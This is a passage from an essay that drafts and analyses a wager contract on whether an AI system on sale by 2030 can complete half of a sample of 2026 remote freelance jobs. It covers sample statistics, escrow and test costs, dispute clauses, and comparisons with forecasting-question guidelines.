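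Human clients may disagree more often than evaluators did in past tests. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but AI failed nearly every project. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of how often clients would agree if AI passed half of the jobs. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex.

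Clause 7 uses a count because nobody can observe the "true rate", the share of all such jobs that the system could do. If that rate were exactly 50%, the standard error in a sample of 200 would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Suppose the contract required a true acceptance rate above 50%, and clients accepted 104 of 200 jobs, or 52%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 59%, so Bob could argue that Ann hadn't shown the true rate was above 50%. At that level of confidence, any result from 87 to 113 accepted jobs would leave the bet unsettled. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 2,500 jobs.

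With a count, 104 is a win and no one has to argue about intervals. Luck still matters, because a system with a true rate of 45% has about a 9% chance of passing, one at 50% has a 53% chance, and one at 55% has a 93% chance. Ann and Bob can allow for this when they agree on the odds.

### Dates and money

> 8. Ann may call one early test between January 2028 and June 2030. The final test takes place between January and March 2031. The tester takes the jobs in random order and stops once clients have accepted 100 or rejected 101.
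> 9. At signing, Ann deposits $300,000 and Bob $200,000 with an escrow agent, who holds them in inflation-linked government bonds. The winner takes everything.
> 10. Each also puts $50,000 into a test fund. Ann pays for the early test herself if the system fails it. Ann and Bob share whatever is left in the fund.
> 11. If the system passes the early test, the bet ends at once. Either side may concede at any time. Once the bet has settled, nothing reopens it.

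The test is expensive. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per project and kept 240 of the 550 they collected. At that price and acceptance rate, 420 usable jobs would cost about $39,000. Running the AI on 200 jobs would cost up to $30,000. Having three clients review each of 240 pieces would cost about $22,000, assuming each of the 720 reviews takes half an hour at $60 an hour. That leaves $9,000 of the fund for the tester's own work, which is probably too little.

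These costs change who should bet. Ann's break-even chance is 60% on the stakes alone. If the whole fund gets spent, she has to put the chance at 70% or more to cover her $50,000, and Bob has to put it at 50% or less. In general, the two sides' estimates must differ by at least the cost of the test divided by the pot, which here is 20 percentage points. People with smaller stakes could share a test, as the three pairs in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* share one data series.

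If the final result is obvious by late 2030 and Ann hasn't called an early test, the loser can also save money by conceding, which avoids the final test and gets them back about $30,000 from the fund.

Ann stakes more than Bob because recent progress favours her. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, so the odds against AI completing a project fell from 39:1 to about 5.3:1. If they fell by the same factor again, the score would reach 58%. Bob can answer that two scores are a poor basis for a forecast, that longer time limits and better software explain part of the improvement, and that the remaining jobs may be harder. Still, he would be unwise to accept even odds on this sample, which includes the writing jobs that the index left out.

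### When something goes wrong

> 12. The judge, or the substitute judge if the first is unavailable, decides whether the tester, Ann and Bob have followed these clauses, but doesn't mark any work. If a clause becomes impossible to carry out, the judge applies the closest workable version. The purpose of this bet is to find out whether an AI on sale by the end of 2030 could do at least half of a fair sample of 2026's remote freelance jobs.
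> 13. If the tester can't run a test, the substitute tester does. If the system becomes unavailable partway through, the results stand if they already decide the test. Otherwise Ann may nominate another company's system, which starts the sample again. If the final test isn't complete by 30 September 2031, each side gets its stake back, unless one side caused the failure, in which case that side loses.
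> 14. Any change to this contract needs both signatures and may leave nothing to fill in later. Nobody may change it after seeing any test result.

Ann and Bob would name a tester, a judge and a substitute for each in the signed copy. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a bet from 2016 on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. By then it was unclear what counted as a "restaurant", "selling" or "regularly", and one candidate was a test kitchen that gave the meat away. The two sides had to find an arbiter, who was still unsure of the verdict after giving it.

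Testers can lose access to a system partway through a test. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that testers had evaluated Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects when the American government restricted access to it. It scored 16.1% on those 218 and would have scored 14.6% overall if it had failed all the rest, so the gap hardly mattered. But if clients had accepted 95 of the first 180 jobs in Ann and Bob's test, who gets the $500,000 would depend on the missing 20.

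Gil also gives an example of a contract without a substitute source. Traders on the exchange TradeSports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile, and the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched one, but the department refused to confirm the details, so the exchange settled the contract as No.

### Five futures

| What happens | Winner | Deciding clause | What people still have to judge |
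|---|---|---|---|
| In 2029 clients accept 100 of the first 125 jobs | Ann, at once | 7 and 11 | Whether each piece of work is acceptable |
| In 2031 clients reject 101 of the first 130 jobs | Bob | 7 and 8 | The same |
| Clients accept 99 of 200 in the final test | Bob | 7 | Whether the tester broke a rule that affected the result |
| A company builds a capable system but never sells it, and the best one on sale fails | Bob | 3 | Whether limited access counts as being on sale |
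| A company declares AGI, and nobody has tested its system | Nobody yet | None, so the bet continues | Nothing, unless Ann nominates the system |

After a score of 99, Ann will search the records for one unfair rejection. Clause 12 prevents the judge from marking the work again, so Ann needs evidence that somebody broke a rule, for example that a client knew which pieces came from an AI. If she finds it, the judge has to decide whether to replace that job with a spare. Complaints about faulty briefs should therefore reach the judge before the tester announces the count.

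Bob wins at 99, but he may still be wrong about AI, since the system's true acceptance rate could easily be above 50%. A sliding payment would make any single job matter less. Ann could receive nothing for 90 accepted jobs or fewer, 5% of the pot for each accepted job above 90, and the whole pot for 110 or more. A score of 99 would then give her 45%, or $225,000. But at any score from 90 to 110, Ann and Bob would have a reason to argue over a job worth $25,000, whereas under the original rule they would only have a reason to dispute the hundredth.

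Ann has more reason to feel cheated if a company keeps a capable system for itself. She may have been right about the technology, and the terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet would have protected her, because they only require AI to be technically able to do a task. But their judges have to estimate what an untested system could do, while Ann and Bob's tester can buy a system and try it. The clause still leaves some borderline cases. "Without special approval" excludes a product sold only to customers the company has vetted, but the judge might have to decide whether an identity check counts as special approval.

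The declaration of AGI changes nothing in the contract. If the company is already selling the system, Ann can nominate it to test the claim. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises writers to avoid questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because public figures under pressure tend to choose vague wording. Greg Brockman's remarks about Astra are a good example.

### How the contract compares with published advice

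Most of the clauses follow standard advice. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tells writers to define their terms, plan for borderline cases and name alternative sources. It also recommends the clairvoyant test. Ann and Bob's contract passes because they have paid in advance for the contract's test to be run, so a clairvoyant can look up the count.

Paying in advance also avoids what *Best practices for question writing* calls a "trivial pathway", in which an unrelated cause decides the result. Its example is a question about superhuman play in Angry Birds, where the answer depended on whether anybody would bother to try. The guide also warns against thresholds such as "100% of jobs", because a few odd occupations could delay the result for years. A threshold of half avoids that, although Ann and Bob should raise it if they both come to expect an easy pass.

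The contract would also take too much work to resolve. Metaculus normally rejects a question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes, and here the clients alone need 360 hours. The headline, "AI can do most remote work", also claims more than the criteria do, against the checklist's advice. An accurate headline would be "An AI on sale by the end of 2030 can do half of a sample of 2026 freelance jobs".

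*Systematizing Epistemics*, a forum post on how to resolve forecasts, describes a choice between writing the details upfront and stating principles with a procedure for deciding the details later. Ann and Bob write out the details of the test upfront, and use principles and a procedure in clause 12 for events they can't foresee. Before signing, they could also pay a few hundred dollars to anyone who finds a flaw in the contract, a practice Gil describes at Polymarket. A stranger trying to win without meeting the purpose in clause 12 will probably see loopholes that Ann and Bob no longer notice after weeks of negotiating.

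### What the clauses cost

Each clause makes the bet easier to settle and moves it further from what people mean by AGI. "Remote work" leaves out plumbing and surgery. Using freelance jobs leaves out most of what employees do, such as managing colleagues or remembering what a client wanted last year. The ban on conversation removes tutoring and customer service. Old jobs can't show whether AI could do new kinds of work, and the sale requirement makes the result depend partly on business decisions and government policy. Counting jobs gives a $20 logo the same weight as a $10,000 building design. In the Remote Labor Index's original results, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of their total value.

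So Ann could win even if AGI hasn't arrived. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores high on such tests to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Gil notes that a looser question with a trusted arbiter can stay closer to what the bettors care about, though they would then be betting partly on the arbiter's judgment.

Gil's other suggestion is to ask about several proxies. Ann and Bob could divide their stakes among bets that leave out different things.

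| Bet | What it adds | Its own weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clients accept 100 of 200 freelance jobs | A wide range of paid work | One-off jobs without colleagues |
| Managers choose to keep an AI after a three-month trial in at least 10 of 20 remote posts | Meetings, questions, disorganised files and long memory | Few posts, and managers know it is an AI |
| A robot completes 15 of 20 household jobs in homes it has never seen | Physical work | Progress may depend on hardware |
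| Output per person rises 15% above its previous peak | Effects on the whole economy | Growth may come years after AGI, or never |

Suppose each of three proxies has an 80% chance of being met if AGI has arrived and a 30% chance if it hasn't. If Ann bets on a single proxy, she loses 20% of the time when AGI is here and wins 30% of the time when it isn't. If she needs two of the three proxies, and their errors are independent, those figures fall to about 10% and 22%. If the errors always occur together, the figures don't fall at all. Three tests of desk work would have errors that nearly always occur together, since one advance could let AI pass them all without being able to do anything else. A robot test and a desk-work test are more likely to give wrong results for different reasons.

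Ann and Bob can give each bet its own stake and odds, without combining the results into a verdict on AGI. Ann could then collect on the freelance jobs and pay on the robot. Extra bets cost money if they need new tests, and two busy people may draft the fourth one carelessly. The growth bet is the cheapest to add because government statisticians already publish the figures.
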